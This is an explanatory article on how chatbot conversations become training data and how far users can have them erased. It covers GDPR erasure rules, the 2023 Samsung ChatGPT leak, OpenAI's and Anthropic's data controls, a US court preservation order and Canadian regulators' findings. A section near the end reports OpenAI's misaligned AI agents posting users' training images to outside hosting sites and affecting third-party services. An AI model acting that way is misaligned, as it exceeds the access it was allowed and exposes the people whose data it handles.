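# Chatbot conversations as training data, and whether they can be erased

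## How a chatbot conversation becomes training data, and what erasing it means

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from the web and other published sources, but some comes from the chatbot's users. Companies that run chatbots store what people type and often train later models on it, by default for most consumer accounts. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, and some later want a conversation erased. They can delete the chat in seconds, but by then the company may hold the conversation in several other forms, and deleting the chat does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

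Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues (2023) examined whether the right to be forgotten, which European law developed with search engines in mind, can work for language models. Their paper, *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models*, appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. Most of them worked at Data61, the data science arm of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

### Five places a conversation can end up

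1. The chat log is the stored record of a user's prompts, uploads and the chatbot's replies, tied to an account. This is what the user sees in the history and what the delete button acts on.
2. The memory feature holds notes that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next, such as the user's job or a food allergy. In OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) deleting a memory is a separate step from deleting a conversation.
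3. Safety and human-review records are what a company keeps when a filter flags a conversation or a person reads it to check for misuse. OpenAI monitors content on its services, and it may keep material that led to a ban even after the user deletes it.
4. The training copy is a copy of the conversation that the company takes from the chat logs and prepares for training. Preparation can include disassociation, which means cutting the link between the copy and the account it came from.
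5. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model outputs. No conversation sits there as a file. A model can still retain particular passages of its training text and reproduce them, which researchers call memorization.

Logs, memories, review records and training copies are ordinary stored data, so a company can delete them if it can still tell whose they are. It has no comparable way to delete one person's text from a trained model's weights.

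### How training uses conversations

OpenAI says in its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves "by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless the user opts out. This could cover at least three methods, which differ in what they do with a user's words. OpenAI does not distinguish between them on that page.

The plainest is fine-tuning, further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The company picks conversations in which the chatbot did well, or has someone write a better reply, and trains the model to produce that reply after that prompt. If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the reply, training adjusts the weights to raise

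$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole reply. If the reply repeats the user's name or diagnosis, training makes those words more probable too.

Ratings go into a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which replies people like. For a prompt $x$ and two candidate replies $a$ and $b$, the usual assumption is that a person prefers $a$ with probability

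$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Training sets the reward model's weights so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: it writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the weights shift toward whatever scores well. Zhang and colleagues mention this method in connection with ChatGPT, though in the version they describe people produced the examples by hand. A thumbs up or down from an ordinary user can serve the same purpose, and it takes more along with it than the user may expect. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even when the user has opted out of training.

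Reinforcement learning also needs prompts, and chat logs contain many. The company can discard the old replies, keep only the user's messages, and have the model write new replies for scoring. Because the model is trained to respond to the user's words rather than imitate them, it is probably less likely to retain them word for word than in fine-tuning. Retention is still possible, because a good reply often repeats details from the question.

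OpenAI says it trains on conversations because "exposure to real-world problems and data" makes its models more accurate, more capable in general and safer. Chat logs often show someone asking for help, getting a wrong answer and explaining what was wrong with it, which web pages seldom do. Zhang and colleagues observe that several rounds of exchange also lead people to give more context and personal information than they would type into a search box, for example when they use ChatGPT for medical consultations. The context that makes a conversation useful for training is therefore often what its author would least want to reappear. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, but a company that removed all such context would lose some of what makes the data useful.

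### The right to erasure

The right to be forgotten began with Mario Costeja González, who found that a Google search for his name brought up an old newspaper notice about him. The newspaper and Google both refused to remove it. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a search engine must take down such results on request, unless competing interests outweigh the person's rights. Google processed about 3.2 million requests over the next five years, according to a count cited by Zhang and colleagues.

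The EU then wrote a right to erasure into Article 17 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law that governs how organisations handle personal data. A person can demand erasure on any of six grounds:

- the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for;
- the person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis for using the data;
- the person objects to the use, and the company has no overriding reason to continue;
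- the company used the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- the company collected the data from a child through an online service.

Article 17(3) lists five exceptions: freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. (Zhang and colleagues count four.) A company must act "without undue delay", which in practice means within about one month, with up to two more months for complex or numerous requests.

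### Why a model is not like a search engine

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of personal data. "User chat history" is roughly the chat log, and they think the right to erasure probably covers it. "In-model data" is any personal information that people can get from a model by prompting it. This includes memorized facts and hallucinations, which are false statements the model generates without any source. Zhang and colleagues' comparison with search engines is about in-model data.

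There are two ways to remove information from search results. Someone can take down the source page, and its index entry stops working once the search engine's stored copy expires. Or the engine can delist the link, which leaves the page online but keeps it out of the results. Both work because each index entry points to an identifiable page.

Training blends the influence of every document into the same set of weights, so an engineer cannot delist a person's address by finding the numbers that hold it and blanking them out. Removing the text from the training set is the equivalent of taking down the source page, but it affects only models trained afterward. Hallucinated statements are even harder to erase this way, since there may be no source text to remove.

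Even finding out what to erase is difficult. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to tidy up some web code describing one professor, it added a paragraph about a second person whom nobody had mentioned. They then asked about her directly, and ChatGPT replied that it could find no information about her. People can check what a search engine holds on them by searching for their own names, but a model's answer to the same question proves very little. CSIRO's popular article *Your right to be forgotten* reports the view of one of its cybersecurity researchers that language models cannot store specific personal data at all. That claim is too strong, given the memorization that Zhang and colleagues report, but they agree with the researcher that a model cannot forget a specific item on command.

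The remaining option is retraining, which is slow. Zhang and colleagues compare the deadline of about a month with the training of Meta's LLaMA, which ran from December 2022 to February 2023. With the two-month extension, a company would have about as long as that training run took, which might be enough for a single request. But in 2024 OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests worldwide, more than 2,000 a day, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It answered them in under 72 hours on average, which is too short to retrain a large model, so those answers can only have dealt with stored data. A company could collect requests and honour them all in its next model, but the old one would stay in service in the meantime. Researchers have looked for alternatives, including machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain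 data, and differential privacy, which limits beforehand how much a model can learn from any one person.

The search-engine comparison fits web pages better than chats. When a chat is the source, the company that trained the model also holds the original, so the user does not have to persuade a newspaper to take it down. Deleting the log early enough can keep the text out of training. After training, however, the model has no equivalent of the links that Costeja González asked Google to remove.

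### Consent or legitimate interests

Zhang and colleagues hold that a company needs consent before it collects chat history and trains on it, and that users must be able to withdraw that consent and have the data erased. They offer little argument for this. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which they quote, permits the use of personal data with consent "or some other legitimate basis laid down by law". The GDPR provides several such bases, and the important one here is "legitimate interests", in Article 6(1)(f). OpenAI relies on it in Europe to train on users' content, citing its own interests and those of "third parties and broader society", and gives users an opt-out and a right to object.

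Companies must meet three conditions to rely on such an interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, sets them out in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own.

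The legal basis a company chooses determines whether it can train on the conversations of a user who does nothing. If it relies on consent, it can't use them until the user agrees, and the user can later withdraw consent without giving a reason. If it relies on legitimate interests, it can use them by default. A user who formally objects under Article 21 of the GDPR has to give reasons based on their own situation, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds. An opt-out setting that requires no explanation removes much of this difference, but only for people who find it, and OpenAI's applies only to new conversations.

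Consent has weaknesses too. A user who asks about a sister's illness cannot consent on her behalf, so a rule based only on the user's consent leaves out other people mentioned in the conversation. Consent also doesn't solve the problem of weights already trained on the conversation, because under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful.

EU regulators have so far sided more with the companies than with Zhang and colleagues. In December 2024 the EDPB accepted legitimate interests as a potentially valid basis for training AI models, according to Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024), which also calls it the vaguest basis the GDPR offers. The board listed an unconditional opt-out from the outset among the measures that can help a company pass the balancing test, according to *AI development meets GDPR*,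 a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. The 2026 guidelines, still in draft, add steps against memorization, but they cover only data from outside sources. An organisation's own data, which would include its chat logs, remains subject to the general test.

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would, among other things, add an article on legitimate interests for AI to the GDPR. The data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary, and that if one were added it should at least be clear about the balancing test and the right to object, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April the member states also opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 October they had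 changed their view, and the Council, which represents them, adopted a negotiating position that includes the article, now numbered 88bis.

In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb describes the new article as an automatic permission that would let companies use even decades-old chats without asking anyone. The German trade site KIberblick disagrees. Its *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) argues that the balancing test survives because it is part of Article 6(1)(f), on which the new article rests, and that the right to object applies whatever the legal basis. KIberblick's reading seems to fit the wording better. noyb's worry is more convincing as a prediction of how the balancing test will be applied once lawmakers have named AI training as a legitimate interest.

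None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own view, which Rudl expects in February 2027. In early October the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

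Under the Council's text, health data and other sensitive categories could appear in training data only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them. According to KIberblick, where deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. If this provision survives the negotiations, a company might lawfully leave in the model's weights what a user told a chatbot about an illness, as long as the model never repeats it.

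## The Samsung leak of 2023 and the controls users have now

In March 2023, Samsung Electronics employees pasted confidential source code and the contents of a meeting into ChatGPT. This is probably the best-known example of a company regretting what its staff typed into a chatbot, though some accounts include unproven claims. The leak happened about a month before OpenAI first gave users a simple setting to keep their conversations from being used for training.

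### Three leaks in under twenty days

Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at work because it feared leaks. On 11 March 2023 its chip division, Device Solutions, lifted the block and told staff not to enter private information. By the end of the month Samsung had found three incidents, according to an exclusive in Economist Korea, *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023).

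One employee got an error in a program that downloads measurement data about chip-making equipment, and pasted the faulty source code into ChatGPT to ask for a fix. Another entered code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimize it. A third recorded a meeting on a phone, transcribed it with Clova, an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and gave the transcript to ChatGPT to write up as minutes. The contents of that meeting therefore went through two outside companies' products, although the reporting describes only the use of ChatGPT as a leak.

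All three employees were using ChatGPT for work it does well, and it could hardly have helped them without the real code or transcript. Employees in that position were unlikely to keep obeying a warning not to enter private information.

Samsung first responded by capping each question at 1,024 bytes, roughly a couple of dozen lines of code. The cap made it harder to paste in a whole program, but a short secret still fitted, and an employee could send a long file in pieces. Samsung also began investigating the people involved, warned that it might cut off ChatGPT on the company network after another leak, and considered building its own AI service.

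On 28 April, Samsung imposed a wider ban in Device eXperience (DX), the division that makes phones and home appliances, according to *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023). DX staff could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Outside work they could use them, but not with company information. The chip division, where the three leaks had happened, restricted the tools without banning them entirely. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that Samsung threatened to discipline or dismiss people who broke the rules, then clarified in a revised memo that the ban was temporary.

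The dates in these reports do not quite match. A Bloomberg story carried by The Japan Times (2023), citing Samsung's memo, dates a leak of source code to "earlier in April", but Jeong had already reported the three incidents on 30 March. Either the memo's date was imprecise or there was another leak that nobody has described. Bloomberg could not establish what the code contained, and Samsung declined to comment.

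### Storage, training and reproduction

OpenAI could have stored the pasted text, trained a model on it, or released a model that reproduced it for a stranger. Reports on the case often treat these as the same thing, but the evidence for each is very different.

Storage is the only part that is certain, because the text went to OpenAI's servers as soon as the employees sent it. Samsung told its staff in an internal notice that it could not get such data back. In the later memo, it added that data on outside servers was hard to delete and might reach other users. That could happen without any training, for example if an outsider broke into the stored logs or a bug showed them to the wrong person. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, during the period when Samsung's staff were pasting in their code, though none of the reports on Samsung connects the two.

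OpenAI could have trained on the three Samsung conversations, but nobody has confirmed that it did. Jeong describes the code as having been entered as "learning data", which conflates typing something into ChatGPT with training on it. OpenAI's terms at the time allowed it to train on what people typed, and it asked them not to share sensitive information. Only OpenAI could check whether it picked these conversations for a training set, and the reports contain nothing from the company about it.

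There appears to be no published evidence that ChatGPT reproduced Samsung's confidential information. Clarke (2023) wrote on 4 April, in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip*, that ChatGPT had "started sharing confidential information", including Samsung's equipment measurements and yield data. His source was the trade publication DigiTimes, which was relying on Korean media. In the original report, Jeong made the weaker claim that secrets entered in a question *can* leak to an unspecified number of people. Later coverage seems to have presented this possibility as something that had happened. No contemporary report gives a prompt that brought out Samsung's code, or names anyone who saw it.

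The timing also makes Clarke's version unlikely. Samsung's chip division had allowed ChatGPT for only 24 days when his article appeared. In that time OpenAI would have had to collect the conversations, train on them and release the result, and the model would have had to memorize the code well enough to repeat it. This could have happened, since a small round of fine-tuning can be quick. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, more accurately described reproduction as something employers feared.

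Each risk has its own remedy. A setting that stops training also prevents later models from memorizing and reproducing the text, but it does not stop the provider from storing the conversation. To limit storage, the user has to delete the conversation or choose a service that keeps it for a shorter time. Samsung's memo mentions storage, deletion and disclosure to other users, so a training opt-out alone would not have addressed the company's concerns.

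### The first training setting, and Italy's ban

In the last week of April 2023, a few days before Samsung's ban became public, OpenAI announced that users could turn off their chat history. OpenAI said it would not train on conversations started with history off or show them in the sidebar. It would keep them for 30 days, review them only when needed to check for abuse, and then delete them permanently. OpenAI presented this as easier than its "existing opt-out process", so users could already refuse training, but not through a switch in the settings.

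The new switch controlled both chat history and training, which users might well want to set separately. Someone who needed to return to old conversations for a long project could either leave history on and allow training, or turn both off and lose the record. The people with the most useful histories therefore had the strongest reason to leave training on.

OpenAI was also under pressure from a regulator in those weeks. On 30 March, in response to press reports of the 20 March breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, according to the Rome court that later heard the case (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered OpenAI to take several measures, including an information campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT uses data. Italians had access again by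 early May. The ban may well have hastened the new setting, but OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Italy nor Samsung.

The Garante continued its investigation, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training its models before it started processing personal data, had failed to report the breach to the Garante, and had never run the campaign. OpenAI appealed. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, including the fine and an order to run a second information campaign for six months.

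OpenAI won on jurisdiction alone. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority when its data processing affects people in several countries. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date. The court ruled that the Garante would have kept jurisdiction only if it had already reached a final decision by then. It had not, so it should have handed the file to Ireland.

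The court annulled the fine but did not decide whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training in 2022 and 2023. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up that question (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

### OpenAI's rules for personal accounts

OpenAI has since separated chat history from training. According to its help page *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, but users can turn off the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", and keep their full chat history. If they are signed in, their choice applies on the web and on mobile devices. If they use ChatGPT without an account, it applies only in the browser where they made it.

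The opt-out covers only new conversations, so OpenAI can still train on earlier ones, even if the user archives them. It is less clear whether OpenAI can train on messages that a user adds to an old conversation after opting out, because it promises only not to train on "new conversations".

Opting out also doesn't delete anything. OpenAI keeps saved chats until the user deletes them. A deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Exceptions include copies that OpenAI has already disassociated from the account. Nobody, including OpenAI's support staff, can restore a deleted chat.

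Temporary chat has replaced the 2023 setting, and users choose it for one conversation at a time. The conversation stays out of the history and out of training, though OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The name can mislead. A temporary chat can draw on memories from earlier conversations if the user chooses the personalized version, although it doesn't add new ones. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one, and OpenAI can train on it if the account's training setting is on. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* also warns that when a custom version of ChatGPT sends data to another company, that company's policy applies to the data it receives, and the company may keep it for longer than 30 days.

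| Conversation | Does OpenAI train on it? | How long does OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account, default settings | Yes, it may | Until the user deletes it, then normally up to 30 days |
| Personal account, after opting out | No, with the exceptions below | The same |
| Temporary chat | No, unless the user saves it | Up to 30 days |
| Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspace | No, unless the organization opts in | Depends on the workspace's retention policy |

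Even with training off, a conversation can reach a training set in several ways. The easiest to trigger by accident is rating a response, which lets OpenAI train on the whole conversation. If Samsung's first employee had used a personal account with training off, under today's rules, and clicked the thumbs up after ChatGPT fixed the program, OpenAI could have trained on all the source code. OpenAI discloses this rule on its help pages, but a person rating a response is unlikely to have read them. The page on temporary chat has no rule for ratings, so it is uncertain whether a thumbs up there has the same effect.

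Trusted Access is a narrower exception. Its programs, such as Daybreak Blue, are for what OpenAI calls "more sensitive work". In Daybreak sessions on a personal account, OpenAI may train on the content to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse, even if the user has opted out. The user's choice still applies to the rest of the account's activity. OpenAI's reason is understandable, since these sessions probably contain material it needs to recognise misuse, but they may also be the sessions where users have the most to protect.

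Voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have their own settings. The main switch covers ordinary Codex tasks, but a separate one, "Include environments", controls whether OpenAI can also train on additional context from the environments in which Codex works. Neither the main switch nor an opt-out through OpenAI's privacy portal changes this setting. It may matter more to programmers than the main switch, because an environment can contain far more code than anyone would paste into a chat.

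Opting out stops OpenAI's authorized staff and contractors from reading a user's conversations to improve its models. They can still read the conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has asked for support, or to handle legal matters.

Unlike in April 2023, users can now refuse to have their conversations used for training without losing their chat history. But they have more settings to manage, and someone who has changed the main setting could easily believe that it covers everything. OpenAI could remove much of that risk by showing a warning next to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or by making one setting apply to every product.

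### Business accounts and Samsung's return

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. This applies to ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and to the API, the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. The API rule was already in place in April 2023, when OpenAI announced that a planned business subscription would follow it. If the Samsung employees had sent their code through the API instead of the accounts they used, it would have stayed out of training by default.

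Samsung has since gone back to outside chatbots, this time on business terms. The DX division, which had banned such tools in 2023, allowed its employees to use ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude from 12 June 2026, after a pilot with about 2,500 people (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*). Nine days later OpenAI announced that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX employees worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex. OpenAI calls this one of its largest enterprise deployments (*Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees*, 2026). Samsung relied on its own AI models in the years between, and it now wants to move faster than those alone allow, according to Nam (2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*).

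Under the new arrangement, employees' chats are not used for training unless Samsung opts in, which keeps models from learning to reproduce them. The prompts are still sent to another company's servers and stored there, which is what Samsung objected to in its 2023 notice, but Samsung can now manage its employees' access and set rules for how long their chats are kept. It evidently considers these controls enough, or at least thinks the gain in productivity justifies the remaining risk.

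Business accounts give employees less privacy than they might assume. Eligible Enterprise customers can retrieve even temporary chats for 30 days through a compliance tool, including when the organization has set a different retention period. If an employee asks about an illness in a temporary chat, the chat does not appear in the sidebar, but the employer may still be able to read it.

### Anthropic's change of terms

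For some years Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not normally train on consumers' conversations, unlike OpenAI. In August 2025 it announced new consumer terms, under which it would train on new and resumed chats if the user left a setting on. It also extended storage to up to five years for people who allowed training, and kept its existing 30-day period for everyone else. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps a saved chat for the same length of time whether or not the user allows training.

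OpenAI and Anthropic now have very similar rules on training. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's as permitting training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". Feedback overrides the opt-out at both companies. Anthropic says it "will" train on material when a user gives feedback, while OpenAI says only that it "may".

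## What remains after a user deletes a chat

OpenAI promises to remove a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions. Its *US privacy policy* (2026), updated on 18 May, lets it keep data for longer for legal, safety or security reasons. If the user allowed training, OpenAI also keeps any data it has already "de-identified and disassociated from your account". Its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists the same exceptions for cleared chats, but doesn't limit the exception for de-identified data to users who allowed training.

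Some of what OpenAI keeps is unsurprising, such as payment records and a record of each deletion request, which lets it show that it complied. It denied 12,728 (1.7%) of the deletion requests it received in 2024, citing reasons such as failure to verify the account. It counts the other 739,248 as completed "in whole or in part", without separating the two. If OpenAI erased someone's chat log but kept a disassociated training copy, the request would presumably still count as completed.

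Court orders and disassociation are the exceptions to deletion most likely to affect people who have done nothing unusual. In 2025, one court order covered most of ChatGPT's users.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase, according to the essay *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. Under this legal hold (a duty to keep possible evidence), deleted chats still disappeared from users' accounts, but OpenAI moved the contents to a separate system instead of destroying them.

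The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, and the judge confirmed the Enterprise exemption at a hearing on 27 May. API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI never stores their prompts.

Opting out of training made no difference, because the order was about storage. Temporary chats were probably covered too, since OpenAI's promise to delete them within 30 days has the same exception for legal duties.

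OpenAI argued that the demand to preserve "all output data" was far too broad, broke with industry norms and conflicted with its promises to users. It said the plaintiffs were only speculating that they might find something useful. It asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to the district judge. But the plaintiffs had a reasonable case for preserving at least some deleted chats. If ChatGPT reproduces newspaper articles, the chat logs would show it, and someone who used it to get around a paywall might be more likely than other users to delete the conversation. Without a hold, some of the most relevant evidence could disappear within a month. Still, that doesn't obviously justify keeping everyone's chats. A random sample of deleted conversations would probably have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, with much less intrusion.

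OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September because The New York Times was still demanding it. The set probably starts in April because chats deleted late that month were still awaiting permanent deletion when the order came in May. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and only to meet legal obligations.

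OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, even from those months. When asked whether the order violated the GDPR, it had replied only that it must follow the law and that the demand did not meet its own privacy standards. Whether the order did violate the GDPR is unclear, because the exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, not those under a US court order, but the exception for legal claims might apply.

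The plaintiffs also wanted a large sample of chats. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, according to *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*. This order was separate from the preservation order, and the sample came from several years of ordinary logs. It could therefore include chats from people who had never deleted anything, but not chats that OpenAI had erased before the hold began.

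### How OpenAI separated chats from accounts

OpenAI also de-identifies conversations before training on them, and Canadian regulators have examined how it did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early models behind ChatGPT. The federal privacy commissioner began investigating in April 2023 after a complaint that OpenAI had used someone's personal information without consent. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined that May. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presented their findings three years later.

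OpenAI trained the two models in two stages. The first, pre-training, teaches a model language in general. More than 99% of the text used in this stage came from publicly accessible sources, and the rest was licensed. In the second stage, fine-tuning, OpenAI used a subset of users' conversations, along with examples written by its staff and contractors. The material it collected from users' conversations included prompts, replies, uploaded images and files, and feedback on whether a reply had helped.

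OpenAI prepared these conversations in three ways:

- it left out users who had opted out of training;
- it cut the link between each conversation and the account it came from;
- it filtered out personal identifiers.

OpenAI presumably had to check for an opt-out before cutting the link between the user and the copy, because it needed to know whose conversation it was. After that, opting out could no longer affect the copy.

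This account relies heavily on information from OpenAI itself. The company refused to let the regulators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. The regulators instead used its written submissions, its internal evaluations and interviews with employees. They also tested ChatGPT themselves, but using it does not show how well OpenAI had cleaned its training data.

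OpenAI told the regulators that personal information ended up in its training data only as a by-product of collecting a large and varied body of text. The regulators rejected this and found that the company collected significant amounts of personal information to train its models, although it did not target such information exclusively. The datasets must have contained medical information, people's opinions on sensitive topics and information about children, largely because safeguards were weak at the collection and pre-training stages.

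Even so, the regulators accepted OpenAI's handling of user chats as necessary and proportional, so they did not object in principle to a chatbot company learning from its users' conversations. That finding does not mean users had validly agreed to training, because Canadian law treats consent as a separate requirement. The regulators did find OpenAI's collection of data from the internet and third parties overbroad and inappropriate.

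OpenAI also argued that removing all personal information would be neither feasible nor desirable. It said a model has to learn how names and addresses fit into sentences to answer ordinary requests, and has to recognise private information to refuse to reveal it. Quebec's regulator accepted this, subject to adequate safeguards. Models do need to learn these things, but they could learn much of this from invented names and addresses instead of a particular user's real ones.

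### What the filters miss

After seeing the regulators' preliminary findings, OpenAI told them that it now also masked identifying information about private individuals in its pre-training data, but only for models later than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The protection this gives people depends on the filter's recall, the share of real identifiers it catches.

At the scale of a training set, even a filter with high recall leaves a lot behind. If a set contains $N$ identifiers and the filter has recall $r$, the number left unmasked is

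$$N(1 - r).$$

A filter with 99% recall, for example, would leave 10,000 of one million identifiers unmasked, and one with 98% recall would leave 20,000.

One missed identifier can be enough to reveal who someone is, so the risk to a whole conversation is higher than the risk to any single name or phone number. If a conversation contains $k$ identifiers and the filter catches each one independently with probability $r$ (its recall), the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - r^k$. With ten identifiers, this is about 10% at 99% recall and 18% at 98%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time. Fewer conversations would therefore leak something than the formula suggests, but those that did might leak the same name repeatedly.

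Recall can also be lower on real chats than on the tidier text a company might use to test a filter. Chatbot users make typos, switch languages mid-sentence and paste in badly formatted tables. A company can compensate by making the filter more aggressive, but the filter will then usually mask more harmless text too, which makes the conversations less useful for training.

Masking identifiers also does little to hide identifying context. A user might write that she is the only midwife on a small island and ask how to tell her employer about her own miscarriage. A filter could mask every name, date and telephone number in that conversation, and a neighbour could still recognise her. Recall doesn't measure this risk, because it counts only the details that a test's makers labelled as identifiers. To remove the risk, OpenAI would have to delete or rewrite the story.

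### The image leak of 2026

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The disclosure was in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI's page about its agents' misconduct. *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) describes this as the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

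*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the statement, reports that OpenAI had found 53 instances "to date" and that most of the training and testing data its agents had sent to outside services did not come from users. Many news reports took the number to mean 53 images, but the Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that it could also refer to 53 users, each of whom might have uploaded several.

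The images came from accounts whose owners had not opted out of training. The Brussels Times says these people agreed to it, which is too generous to OpenAI, since training is on by default. OpenAI had already put the images through disassociation. It removed the account details, then used a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.

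Names, contact details and account numbers mostly appear in text. People can also recognise someone in a photograph from a face, a school uniform or the view from a window, none of which is on that list. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when its agents had posted them. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that personal details might survive the anonymization and leak while a model is working, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. They were describing a general risk, and there is no public evidence that anyone has recognised a person in the 53 cases.

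The links were unlisted, so a stranger was unlikely to come across one, but anyone who had a link could probably open it. OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data". By the time of the announcement, the hosting companies had taken down most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to remove the rest. It also said the leaks had happened before it introduced new safeguards.

OpenAI told dozens of outside organisations that its agents might have affected their websites or services, but it did not contact the users whose images had leaked. Constantin reports that OpenAI could not link the images back to accounts. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave this as its reason for not notifying people, and blamed both its technical approach and its privacy policy. Begeek also notes that OpenAI never explained how it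 knew the images came from users. The most likely explanation is that its training files record which dataset an image belongs to, but no longer who uploaded it.

A user who had uploaded a private photograph and allowed training therefore could not tell from OpenAI's announcement whether the photograph was among those posted. Deleting the original chat would not have helped once OpenAI had made the training copy.

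### Why disassociation makes deletion harder

Disassociation did protect these users somewhat, because the leak would have been much worse if the agents had posted account names with the images. It also protects users when a hacker steals a training set or an employee browses through one. But OpenAI would need the link between the data and the account to warn a user about a leak, or to find that user's training copies when they ask for deletion.

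OpenAI also promises in its US privacy policy not to try to re-identify de-identified information unless legally required. California's privacy law requires this kind of public commitment from any company that wants to treat data as de-identified. The commitment protects users from a company that might otherwise remove their names for appearances and restore them later. It also gives OpenAI a respectable reason to keep a training copy of a chat when the user wants it deleted.

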